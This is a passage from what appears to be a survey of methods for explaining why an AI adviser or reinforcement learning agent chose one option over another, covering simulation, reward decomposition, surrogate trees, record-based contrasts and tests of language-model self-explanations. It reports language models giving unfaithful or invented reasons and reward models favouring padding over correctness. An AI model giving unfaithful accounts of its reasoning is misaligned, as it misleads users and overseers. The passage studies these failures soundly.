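1. Turn the foil into a policy. The explainer adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user asked about, so that Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a). The bonus fades as the agent gets further from where it started, and the agent then returns to its usual policy.
2. Simulate both policies for the same number of steps, using a model that predicts the next state.
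3. Translate the simulated states into concepts a user would recognise, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". Separately trained classifiers do this.
4. Remove the consequences that both policies share and put the rest into a ready-made sentence.

The last step is close to Lipton's difference condition, applied to consequences. If both routes pass through the forest, the explanation omits the forest. The method also allows foils that last for many steps, which matters because changing a single action may have little effect.

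The bonus is a delicate part of the method. If it is too small, the simulated agent may not do what the user suggested. The settings can also deliberately let the agent depart from the suggestion when another action would create more chances to follow it later. The user may then be reading about a slightly different foil from the one they had in mind. (The printed formula for the bonus also seems to have a sign reversed, since it gives a penalty to any foil action that earns less than the recommended one.)

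The explainer needs the agent's Q-values and a model of how the world responds to actions. If no such model exists, the explainer can learn one from experience. Van der Waa and colleagues didn't measure fidelity or generation time, and they warn that simulating several policies could take a lot of computation in large problems. In a pilot survey, they showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid. Respondents tended to prefer explanations that gave plenty of information and covered the agent's strategy instead of its next action. In such a simple grid the reason for the next action was mostly obvious, so the preference may not carry over to harder problems.

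*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the consequences of an agent's best and second-best actions as video instead of describing them. COViz runs the agent in a simulator. At each state, it records the two actions, forces the agent to take the second-best, and lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps. It then rewinds the simulator and continues with the best action. In a motorway driving example, the user sees the agent's car and a red outline that moves away from it, showing where the car would have gone after the second-best action.

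COViz needs the agent's ranking of its actions and a simulator that can return to a saved state. It does its computing in advance. If each of the study's 200 simulated runs lasted 80 steps, the limit used in training, the alternatives would add at most 112,000 simulated steps. Amitai and colleagues don't report how long this took. COViz compares the agent's estimates of future reward at the end of each pair of paths and shows the moments where the two estimates differ most.

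The second-best action is a guess at the user's foil, though the software could let the user supply one. It can also be a poor choice because the agent returns to its normal policy after one forced action and may quickly undo the change. When the researchers first selected moments by the gap in Q-values, the two paths were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions, which van der Waa and colleagues' method already allows.

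### Splitting the reward

COViz shows what would happen, but the viewer must infer why the agent prefers one outcome. An earlier paper on the same method, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), describes the method as answering "What if?" and pairs it with reward decomposition, which answers "why?"

Reward decomposition uses the fact that a reward is often a sum of several kinds. In the taxi example, the two kinds are points for fares and penalties for empty driving. The adviser learns a separate Q-value for each kind c, and these add up to the ordinary one: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). The contrast between actions a and b is then one subtraction for each kind:

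Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

| | North | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Empty driving | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| Total | 46 | 43 | +3 |

The driver can now see that going north should bring more fares but also more empty driving. In effect, this turns a learned adviser into an additive model. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten long lists in the same way. They cite the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, then add the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary.

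Someone has to supply the separate rewards before training, so the method doesn't work on an adviser that has already been trained on only the total reward. Once the adviser has learned the separate values, producing a contrast takes almost no time.

The accuracy of the separate values for each kind of reward depends on the training method, and a popular method called HRA gives misleading ones. Q-learning updates its values using the best action in the next state. HRA picks the best action for each kind of reward separately, as if the agent could drive in one direction to pursue fares and in another to avoid empty driving. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the values for every kind using the action with the highest total value. They prove that the separate values then converge to the correct ones in problems small enough to store the Q-values in a table.

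They also checked the values in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the true values exactly. The average error fell almost to zero with their method but stayed large with HRA. In a cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. It did this because, according to its separate values, it could walk into the wall, collect the gold and still get the treasure afterwards, whereas going straight to the treasure would end the game.

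The explanation accurately showed how the agent reached its bad decision, because the agent did choose by adding up those values, but it wrongly predicted that the agent would collect the gold. A developer looking for the fault needs to see that wrong prediction, but someone deciding whether to take the agent's advice could easily mistake the values for real consequences.

In a simulated moon landing, the same team also found that the agent's choices near the ground unexpectedly depended almost entirely on shaping rewards (extra rewards that developers add to speed up learning) and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The agent still landed safely, but its developers might not have wanted it to work that way.

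*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people without AI training could use these values. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose what to attack. Some saw bars for six kinds of reward, some saw maps of the parts of the game that affected each bar, some saw both, and some saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions.

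Only people who saw both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for the maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Success at predicting the agent's next attack varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group clearly improved as the game went on.

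The bars also exposed a fault: the agent's values predicted heavy penalties for hurting its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. The agent had learned the value of its behaviour while it was still trying random moves, some of which hit friendly targets. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

### Combining bars and videos

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies of COViz and reward decomposition using three simulated drivers trained with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw each driver in four situations and then judged which of two rewards it prioritized. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

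| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the driver, no explanation | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either explanation alone, and COViz and the bars did not differ significantly. In the earlier paper, participants could also answer that the driver had no preference, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. If that option was available here too, neither explanation alone did much better than guessing.

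People who saw only the bars saw them just for the action the driver took, so their explanation was unilateral. Those who saw the bars and the video also got bars for the alternative, so the improvement could have come from the second set of bars, the video or both. Adding a group that saw both sets of bars without the video would have settled this and directly tested reward decomposition as a contrastive explanation.

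People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them. The first study didn't have this problem and found nearly the same gain. The result also depended somewhat on the choice of moments. When the researchers selected moments at random from the driver's typical behaviour, the less informative ones left people doing worse than chance with either explanation alone, though people still did better with the combination.

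The combination helped people most, but 26 of the 49 participants in the second study ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing". Twenty-eight ranked COViz first. Satisfaction and confidence ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Ratings like those in the ADESSE study may therefore be a poor guide to how much people have understood.

### Letting the user describe the foil

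A user may want to compare the recommendation with something less specific than a single action. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn questions in ordinary English into simulations. They tested the system on a controller for two pumps that keep water at the right levels in four connected tanks. It accepts three kinds of foil:

- A different action, such as running a pump at 2.5 volts for a certain period.
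- A different style, such as "more conservative". Each pump setting then moves only part of the way from the last one towards the setting the controller recommends. If the pump is at 2 volts and the controller recommends 5, a factor of 0.3 gives 2.9.
- A different policy, such as simply switching the pumps on and off. A language model writes the code for it, and others check and correct the code.

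The system simulates the foil and compares the resulting water levels and rewards with those of the original controller. In one case, the level in a tank briefly moved in the wrong direction after the target changed, and the user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite. The simulation showed that doing the opposite would have fixed the problem in that tank but worsened a similar problem in another.

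TalkToAgent can also split the reward without retraining the controller. A language model rewrites the reward code to return each part separately, and the system adds up each part over a simulated future. This requires the reward code, a simulator and the trained policy, but not learned Q-values for each part.

Kim and colleagues measured how often the system correctly classified the type of question it received. On 90 test questions, its accuracy was 97.5% with GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, and 88.7% with the smallest model they tried. These figures measure whether the system picks the right tool, not whether its written explanation is accurate. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without involving users, and didn't report generation times.

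### Measuring fidelity with VisionMask

Several of these methods compare rewards or outcomes, but none identifies which parts of the current situation led to the recommendation. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, addresses this for agents that make decisions from images. Their method, VisionMask, highlights the pixels that matter for each possible action. They train it in four steps:

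1. A neural network receives the image and produces one map for each action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. The software keeps the pixels that a map highlights and replaces the rest with plain background.
3. It gives the altered image to the agent and records how strongly the agent favours each action.
4. It adjusts the network so that the map for the chosen action leads the agent to choose that action again, while the maps for other actions lead it away. Removing the highlighted pixels should leave the agent with no preference. A penalty on the size of the maps stops the network from highlighting everything.

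Zuo and colleagues measured fidelity in three ways. The simplest, which they call accuracy, is how often the agent chooses the same action when it is given only the highlighted pixels. The second starts with a blank image, adds pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the agent's confidence in its original choice rises. The third removes the most important pixels first and records how quickly that confidence falls.

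The table shows the accuracy in six simulated environments, as percentages. The alternatives were LIME and four other methods that highlight pixels.

| Environment | VisionMask | Best alternative | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 92.2 | 78.7 |
| Enduro (racing) | 98.7 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 | 84.5 |
| VizDoom (3D shooting) | 87.8 | 84.2 | 72.1 |
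| Motorway driving | 98.1 | 97.6 | 77.8 |

VisionMask also scored best for adding pixels in all six environments, and for removing them in all but Super Mario Bros. Some margins were small. In motorway driving, all six methods scored between 22.1 and 25.8 for adding pixels, where higher is better.

High accuracy alone is not enough, because a map that highlights the whole image would score 100%. The best alternative in the racing game, a method called RISE, came close to this, with almost uniform maps that had a sparseness score of 0.5, compared with 80.0 for VisionMask. VisionMask has an advantage on accuracy because its training directly rewards getting the agent to repeat its choice. The masked images look unlike anything the agent normally sees, so a map could in principle push it towards the right action without showing what led to the original decision.

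The contrast with a particular foil is weaker than the method's description suggests. VisionMask produces a map for every action, so a user could compare the map for braking with the map for changing lanes. But the training only requires a foil's map to lead the agent away from the action it chose. The map doesn't have to lead the agent to the foil, and Zuo and colleagues allow it to be completely blank. The fidelity scores cover only the chosen action's map, so they don't show whether the other maps contain the real reasons for a foil.

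A user can get a more direct answer, a counterfactual explanation, by erasing a highlighted object and seeing whether the agent switches to the foil. So far, few methods automatically search for a similar state in which the agent would act differently, and according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied them only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

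In the human study, 63 people saw nine of the agents' decisions with VisionMask's maps, and more than 89% said the maps helped them understand. They had no other explanation to compare the maps with and didn't have to predict what an agent would do.

Training VisionMask took about 40 minutes for Super Mario Bros. It requires access to the agent's own neural network, because the software has to trace errors back through that network to adjust the maps, so someone who can only query the agent couldn't train VisionMask for it. Once trained, VisionMask needs only the image and the agent's chosen action. Zuo and colleagues don't report how long one explanation takes, but it should be quick because the trained network only has to process one image.

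## Explaining an adviser from its inputs and outputs alone

A hospital that buys an AI adviser may never see its code, weights or scores. It has the patients' records and the adviser's recommendations, and perhaps permission to submit new cases. With that permission, an explainer can usually find out which facts made the adviser recommend P rather than Q. Past records alone support weaker answers. Neither records nor new cases show how the adviser turned those facts into a recommendation.

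### A decision tree put into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain an agent's action from the situations it faced and the actions it took. Their main test is a simulated rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. A standard algorithm called DAgger lets the unfinished tree choose actions, finds out what the agent would have done in the situations that result, adds those answers to the data and fits the tree again.
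2. Run the current situation through the tree and keep the branch it follows. This is a list of conditions, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", that ends in an action.
3. Give the branch to a language model, along with the action, a description of the task and three sample explanations by a human expert. The model writes the explanation.

The paper describes this as using only observed behaviour, but step 1 requires knowing what the agent would do in situations the tree reached, which normally takes query access to the agent.

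In the rescue task, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time. They matched it less often in the video game Pac-Man (78%) and in a grid puzzle called BabyAI (75%). The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent agree. This stops it from explaining an action the agent didn't take, but it leaves about a quarter of the BabyAI decisions unexplained. Even when the tree and the agent agree, they may have chosen the action for different reasons.

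Zhang and colleagues wrote the rescue agents' policies themselves, so they knew which strategy each agent followed. A "search" agent explored every room before doing anything else, a "rescue" agent dealt with rubble and victims as it found them, and a third agent followed a fixed route and ignored both. The most informative tests used ambiguous moments, when searching and rescuing call for the same move now but different moves next. An expert checked GPT-4's explanations in batches of 20. The table shows how many explanations correctly identified the agent's strategy.

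| Agent | Given the tree's branch | Given examples of past behaviour | Given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moments | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moments | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the branch, GPT-4 tended to explain an agent's actions in a rescue task as attempts to rescue people. These explanations were plausible for a sensible agent, but they were nearly always wrong for two of the three agents.

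The branch was less useful for identifying the agent's specific goal. In ambiguous moments, only 35% of the explanations named the room the search agent was heading for. When that agent was one move from its goal, explanations based on the branch named the goal less often (70%) than those based on past behaviour (95%) or on neither (90%). A branch contains conditions but no goals, so the language model has to guess the agent's goal. One sample branch in the paper has 32 conditions, most of them about where the rubble and the two agents are not.

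GPT-4 also used its explanations to predict the agent's next move. With the branch, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in five of the six tests with search and rescue agents. It was right only 40% of the time when the rescue agent was about to reach its goal, because the branch covers the current action and contains little information about what follows. For the fixed-route agent, examples of past behaviour led to better predictions than the branch (65% against 40%). GPT-4's explanations described the agent's movement north and south but never identified the reason for it, so an explanation can help someone predict an agent even when the reason it gives is wrong.

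### Invented content

Language models sometimes produce false statements, such as that a room contains a victim when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced far fewer false statements when it was given the branch, though they plot the rates without giving figures. GPT-4 sometimes produced more false statements when given examples of past behaviour than when given no information about behaviour, apparently because its answers were more cautious without that information.

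In one study, 29 people, most of them students, predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, the branch's conditions alone, or explanations based on past behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, though the paper's main text and appendix assign these figures to different comparisons. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-based explanations and those by a human expert, but a study this small could easily miss a difference.

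The participants could not detect made-up content. The explanations they marked as containing something false were not significantly more likely to contain anything false. They also had no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the ones based on past behaviour. In interviews, some people admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it might have fitted a different agent. Readers' approval is therefore a poor check on such explanations, and they have to be checked before anyone reads them.

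The method explains one action and has no way to include a foil. It fits the tree once, and each explanation then needs a quick look-up and a reply from the language model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

### Contrastive rules from a surrogate

A tree that imitates an adviser also has branches that end in the foil, and *ReasonX* uses them. The tool works on tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications:

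1. Fit a decision tree to the adviser's outputs, and write each branch as a set of inequalities.
2. Collect the branches that end in the foil.
3. Add any restrictions the user sets, such as "age can't go down", and discard the branches that can't satisfy them. The rest are the contrastive rules.
4. If the user wants the smallest change, find the point on each remaining branch that is closest to the actual case.
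5. Generate cases that fit the rule, 10,000 by default, and ask the adviser about them. The proportion that receive the foil is the rule's own fidelity.

In one example, the adviser is XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, which predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A surrogate three questions deep agreed with it on 92.1% of new cases, a measure called fidelity. The model classed a 41-year-old man as a high earner, and the surrogate's branch for him required a capital gain above $7,073.50. According to the contrastive rule, the prediction would be "$50,000 or less" if his capital gain were at most $4,243.50 and his capital loss at most $1,805, with his race, sex, type of employer and education unchanged. The rule's fidelity was 99.8%.

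Deeper trees raised the overall fidelity to 94.0% with four levels and 94.8% with five, but made the rules longer. Excluding the initial set-up, finding the closest contrastive cases took about 0.05 to 2.1 seconds, depending on the depth, the restrictions and the distance measure. Producing a rule for the original prediction took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.3 for ANCHORS, a method that queries the model again for each explanation.

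*ReasonX* also found much closer contrastive cases than DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, but it found none for 4% of people, while DiCE always found some. The closer cases may be less impressive than they look, because *ReasonX* measures distance to the surrogate's boundary and the comparison doesn't show how often its cases changed XGBoost's own prediction.

The tool can also answer one of Miller's "but" questions, "why P today, but Q before the update?", by comparing trees from before and after the update. In an example where the model is itself a small tree, retraining moved one threshold for capital gains from $5,095.50 to $5,119. Someone whose gains fell between the two would have been classified as a high earner under the old model but not under the new one. *ReasonX* has had no user study, so the evidence is still computational.

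### How a good surrogate gives bad contrasts

Step 5 matters because a surrogate's overall fidelity is a poor measure of how accurate its contrasts are. Suppose an adviser has recommended P to 100 patients, and each patient's doctor asks why it didn't recommend Q. A surrogate correctly predicts P for 90 of them, so its fidelity is 90%. For each of the 90, it proposes the smallest change to the record that should make the adviser recommend Q instead. When someone makes these changes and sends the records back to the adviser, it recommends Q in only 60 of the 90 cases.

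One small error can cause this. Suppose kidney function is a score from 0 to 100, and the adviser switches from P to Q at 50 while the surrogate switches at 45. The surrogate wrongly predicts Q for the ten patients who score between 45 and 49. It correctly predicts P for another 30 who score below 45, but it proposes raising their score to 45, where the adviser would still recommend P. For the other 60, the proposed change involves a different input, and the surrogate has the right threshold for that input.

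An error that affects few predictions can therefore make many contrasts wrong, because the smallest change always ends at the surrogate's threshold, where the two models are most likely to disagree. Giving explanations only when the surrogate and the adviser agree, as Zhang and colleagues do, would remove the 10 patients with wrong predictions but leave 30 wrong answers among the other 90. The remedy is to test each proposed change on the adviser, which takes one query, and to report the success rate (here 60 out of 90, or about 67%) alongside the overall fidelity.

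*ReasonX* reports that surrogates fitted around individual cases in German credit data had an average fidelity of 95.2% but yielded a contrastive rule for only 65% of the cases. The artificial neighbours used for fitting were sometimes so close to the original case that they all got the same output, and a tree can match those outputs perfectly while containing nothing about the foil.

### Contrasts from records, with a guarantee

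Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, do without a surrogate. Their method compares the case directly with every recorded case that got a different output. Here is how it works for a patient who has a bacterial infection and reduced kidney function, is over 75, and was recommended P:

| Recorded patient | Infection | Kidneys | Age | Recommendation | What differs |
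|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viral | Reduced | Over 75 | No antibiotic | Infection |
| 2 | Bacterial | Normal | Under 75 | Q | Kidneys, age |
| 3 | Viral | Normal | Under 75 | No antibiotic | Infection, kidneys, age |

Each list of differences is enough to change the recommendation. The method drops any list that contains a shorter one, here the third. The remaining lists are the contrastive explanations. Any other output counts as the contrast, as is usual in the logical branch of the field. To answer "why not Q?", one could use only the patients who were recommended Q, which leaves "kidneys and age".

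That answer must be true of the adviser's behaviour, because changing both inputs turns this patient into patient 2, who did get Q. This assumes that the records include everything the adviser receives and that it always gives identical cases the same recommendation. The answer may still include more than necessary. If the hospital later finds a patient over 75 with a bacterial infection and normal kidneys who got Q, the explanation shrinks to "kidneys". New records can shorten a contrastive explanation but can't make it false.

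A surrogate offers no such protection. In an example with four yes-or-no inputs, Marques-Silva and colleagues fitted a decision tree to some of the data. The tree used only input 1, so it implied that changing input 1 would change the output, but in the complete data, it doesn't. From the same partial data, their own method gave two answers, changing inputs 1 and 2 or changing inputs 1 and 4. Both were correct, although changing input 2 alone would have been enough.

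The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary "why P?" explanations, which list inputs that are supposed to be enough for P whatever the other inputs are. One new patient's record can refute such a list. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) define a class of "why" explanations that remain valid as records accumulate, and prove that no others do.

Marques-Silva and colleagues timed their method on 30 datasets with 1,000 to more than a million records and 10 to 250 inputs. Finding one contrastive explanation took at most 16.3 seconds once the lists of differences were ready. Finding all of them took up to 31,176 seconds (almost nine hours), but only seven datasets took more than 250 seconds. In the worst case, doubling the number of records quadruples the time needed to find all the explanations. A doctor could probably wait for one explanation, but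 it may not be the one that interests her.

These experiments explained the labels already in the datasets, so they show how the method scales but not how well it explains an actual adviser. They also counted any two unequal values as different, even ages of 76 and 77, so with precise measurements nearly every input would count as a difference. Grouping the values into ranges would help, but the guarantee would then depend on the adviser treating everyone within a range alike.

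### Checking reasons by editing the options

Records and tables don't suit an adviser that compares pieces of text. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, study reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it on the scores. A reward model that helped someone choose between two drafts would be an adviser, and the lower-scoring draft would be the foil. Their method trains a separate language model to give the reasons:

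1. GPT-4o suggests reasons for the reward model's preference in 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model learns to imitate it.
2. The smaller model proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another model tests each reason with two edits. It adds the feature in question to the losing response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the winning one, which should lower the score.
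4. The smaller model trains again, this time to favour reasons that passed both tests over reasons that didn't.

The finished explainer produces reasons for new pairs without any editing. He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs, with three reward models and three versions of the explainer. They measured how many reasons passed both edits, and how often another language model could identify the reward model's preferred response from only the reason and the two responses.

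| Source of the reasons | Passed both edits | Pointed to the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer before step 4 | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| RewardExplainer after step 4 | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Training on the test results clearly helped. The best version pointed to the preferred response about nine times in ten, but fewer than half of its reasons passed both edits. A reason can correctly describe a difference between the two responses even if that difference doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

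The editing test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts. In one example, the winning response to a confused question about waves scored 4.6 and the losing one −4.2. Removing an invitation to say what kind of wave the user meant lowered the winner's score by only 0.3, which still counted as a success. Because an edit doesn't have to make the losing response win, a reason that passes may explain only a small part of the preference. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests, and He and colleagues don't report results for random edits.

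Editing a text can change several things at once. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the better response won because it answered directly before giving context. To test this, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the losing response, which was muddled about whether cattle have wings. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit made the response more correct as well as more direct.

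The method can still expose bad reasons for a preference. In one example, two responses to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 were both wrong. The correct answer is v = −1, but one response gave v = 24 with worked steps and the other gave v = 4 without any. The reward model scored the response with steps higher, and removing the steps cut that response's score by 3.6. The explanation therefore shows that the preference had little to do with getting the right answer.

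Training each of the two smaller versions of the explainer took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. He and colleagues don't report how long a single explanation takes, but it should be quick because the explainer needs only one pass and no queries. An explanation produced this way is untested, so the two edits are worth running before anyone relies on it for an important choice.

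### What logs and queries can establish

If every recorded patient with reduced kidney function is over 75 and every other patient is younger, an adviser that responds to kidney function and one that responds to age produce the same records. Any method that works only from the records must therefore explain both advisers the same way, and if it names a single reason, it will be wrong about one of them. More records of the same kind won't help. A decision tree would pick one of the two inputs more or less arbitrarily, whereas the method of Marques-Silva and colleagues would give "kidneys and age", which is vague but true of both advisers.

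One query about a young patient with reduced kidney function can answer the question, but only if the adviser accepts patients unlike those in the records. Some systems take cases only from real files. Some combinations of values can't occur in a real patient, and an adviser's response to them may reveal little about how it treats real patients. *ReasonX* has this problem because it chooses the cases it uses to test a rule evenly from the permitted range, ignoring which values tend to occur together.

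The explainer also has to choose its queries well. If a patient is old and has weak kidneys, and either is enough for the adviser to recommend P, changing only one has no effect. Someone who tested only single changes would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination is impractical when there are many inputs. Queries can prove that a particular change makes Q win, but rarely that no smaller change would. LIME also relies on queries, and it was slower than ADESSE at explaining taxi and wildfire advice.

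Querying an adviser, however many times, can't reveal how it gets from input to recommendation. One adviser might follow the rule "reduced kidney function, so not Q", while another might estimate how much harm each drug would do and choose the less harmful one. If they give the same recommendation for every possible patient, no test from outside can tell them apart. The explainer can establish that reduced kidney function made the difference, but not that the adviser "was worried about kidney damage". Language models tend to add motives of this kind. The adviser's own account of its reasons is also an output, so it has to be tested too.

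Finally, an adviser that only ranks its options doesn't show how close the decision was. P may have beaten Q by 51 points to 49 or by 99 to 1. Further queries can partly fill this gap by showing how far an input must move before the ranking changes. For the route planner described earlier, someone without access to the total scores could discover that route B wins once A's time score drops below 0.84. They couldn't discover that A's lead was 0.03 points, since the planner could rescale all its totals without changing any recommendation. RewardExplainer's tests could also run on rankings, by having the reward model compare a response with its edited version, but they would then show only the direction of each effect.

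### Whether behaviour is all a decider needs

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe what happens inside the agent, but they argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People use rough mental models to explain what pets and other people do, and they successfully plan around that behavior without knowing what goes on in anyone's brain.

For the person making the decision, this is largely right. A doctor who learns that normal kidney function would have switched the recommendation to Q can check whether the kidney reading is correct and ask whether it should count for so much in this patient. Both steps depend only on how the adviser behaves. Behavioural reasons can also help developers. He and colleagues used such reasons to find six habits, such as padding, that reward models seemed to favour for no good reason, and retrained the models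 on examples that counteracted them. The models' scores on a test of resistance to such tricks rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points. Most of that gain also came from retraining on the same amount of ordinary data, and the targeted examples added a further 0.4 to 3.1 points.

But the reply assumes that the behavioural claims are true, and an explanation can be useful to the reader even if they aren't. Zhang and colleagues' participants predicted the agent better with its explanations but failed to notice the invented parts. A doctor is worse off than those participants, because she may act on one false detail and never see the adviser's next move. "Faithful enough" should therefore mean at least that someone has tried the stated change on the adviser and seen it recommend the foil.

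Behavioural explanations are also least reliable for a patient unlike any the explainer has tried, which may be when the doctor needs them most. Two advisers can agree on every tested case and still recommend different things for that patient. Knowing how the advisers work inside might show where they would differ, but someone with only query access has to think of the case and run it through both.

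## Language models that state why they rejected an option

A person can ask a language model "why not B?" and immediately get a fluent reason, with no need for a separate explainer. But the model can produce that reason without any record of how it reached its first answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations depends so heavily on the model and the task that they "cannot generally be trusted".

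When a language model rejects an option, it often names something the option lacks. One can test such a reason by adding what was missing and asking the model again.

### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026) turned this idea into a controlled test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* In one example, the question was which film's director died later, The Hole (1960) or Nootrukku Nooru. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, read short profiles of six films and chose Nootrukku Nooru. When asked what it had ruled out, it named a 1921 film, The Hole in the Wall, and gave as its reason that the film's profile left out the director's death. The test then goes as follows:

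1. Add a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected film's profile, and ask the original question again in a new conversation. The sentence comes from another film's profile, with the name changed. Here it gave 2010 as the year the director died. It doesn't have to be true, because the stated reason was only that the profile didn't mention a death.
2. Do the same with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, to see whether any added text would have changed the choice.
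3. Add each sentence in turn to the profile of a film the model never mentioned, to see whether it matters which profile changes.
4. Ask again with nothing changed, to check that the model repeats its choice.

The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* only when that film's profile contained the missing fact, and it cited the new sentence as its reason. The stated reason therefore affected the choice, but it was a bad reason because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*.

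The model picks the foil here, so it may not be the one a person has in mind. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, 72.5% of replies contained a reason of this kind when Rastogi asked for one, and 20.8% when he didn't. About 32% of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Anyone can catch those by reading the profile, and the test covers only the other specific reasons.

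### How often the reason mattered

Rastogi ran the test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He got 387 usable cases from questions with four options, then 563 from questions with six. He also tested three other models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with four options and got 314 usable cases.

Each cell in the table compares two edits. The first number is how many cases there were in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited option, and the second is how many there were in which only the second edit did. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant after correction for all twelve comparisons.

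| Edits compared | First three models, four options | Same models, six options | Other models, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 25 / 7* | 32 / 15 | 10 / 6 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned option | 17 / 6 | 22 / 5* | 13 / 4 |
| Missing fact at the rejected option or at an unmentioned one | 34 / 18 | 51 / 25* | 15 / 18 |
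| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option or at an unmentioned one | 19 / 9 | 36 / 9* | 11 / 9 |

The result in the top left cell is the best evidence that stated reasons matter, and it stays significant when any one of the three models is left out. But the effect is small. Out of about 380 cases, the missing fact changed the model's choice 18 more times than the irrelevant sentence did, a difference of about 5 percentage points. The result was not significant with six options or with the other models.

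The bottom row shows the most significant result. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected option's profile than in another one. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so a smaller change may be enough to switch the choice to it, but Rastogi had too few suitable cases to tell. Someone who added only the missing fact, without also trying an irrelevant sentence, would attribute to the stated reason some switches that any extra text would have caused.

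Even the best result has a weakness, because the two sentences differed in ways other than the missing fact, such as how natural they sounded. In the third of cases where they were closest in naturalness, the ratio fell from 3.57 (25 to 7) to 2.00 and was no longer significant (p = 0.099).

The small effect doesn't show that most of the stated reasons were false. An option can have several faults, and Rastogi left out every case in which the rejected option was the correct answer. A model that kept its choice may have had other good reasons for it. The test is therefore more informative when the choice changes than when it doesn't.

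The results also depended on the software that read the models' replies. At first, it recorded a rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check. If this error had not been corrected, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

The test needs only query access, and it takes at least two further queries for each reason. Rastogi reports no generation times. The models he used are much smaller than the strongest ones now available, which may behave differently.

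### A true reason that doesn't help

A decision with several independent grounds is a problem for the person receiving the explanation as well as for the test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States because their assets are over the limit and they own a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, an open model, explained that their assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduce their assets and apply again, they will be refused again because of the home.

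The same could happen with the antibiotic adviser if it also checked for allergies. Suppose the patient has reduced kidney function and is allergic to Q. The explanation "Q requires normal kidneys" is true and meets Lipton's difference condition, but a doctor who is given only that explanation might switch to Q once the kidneys recover.

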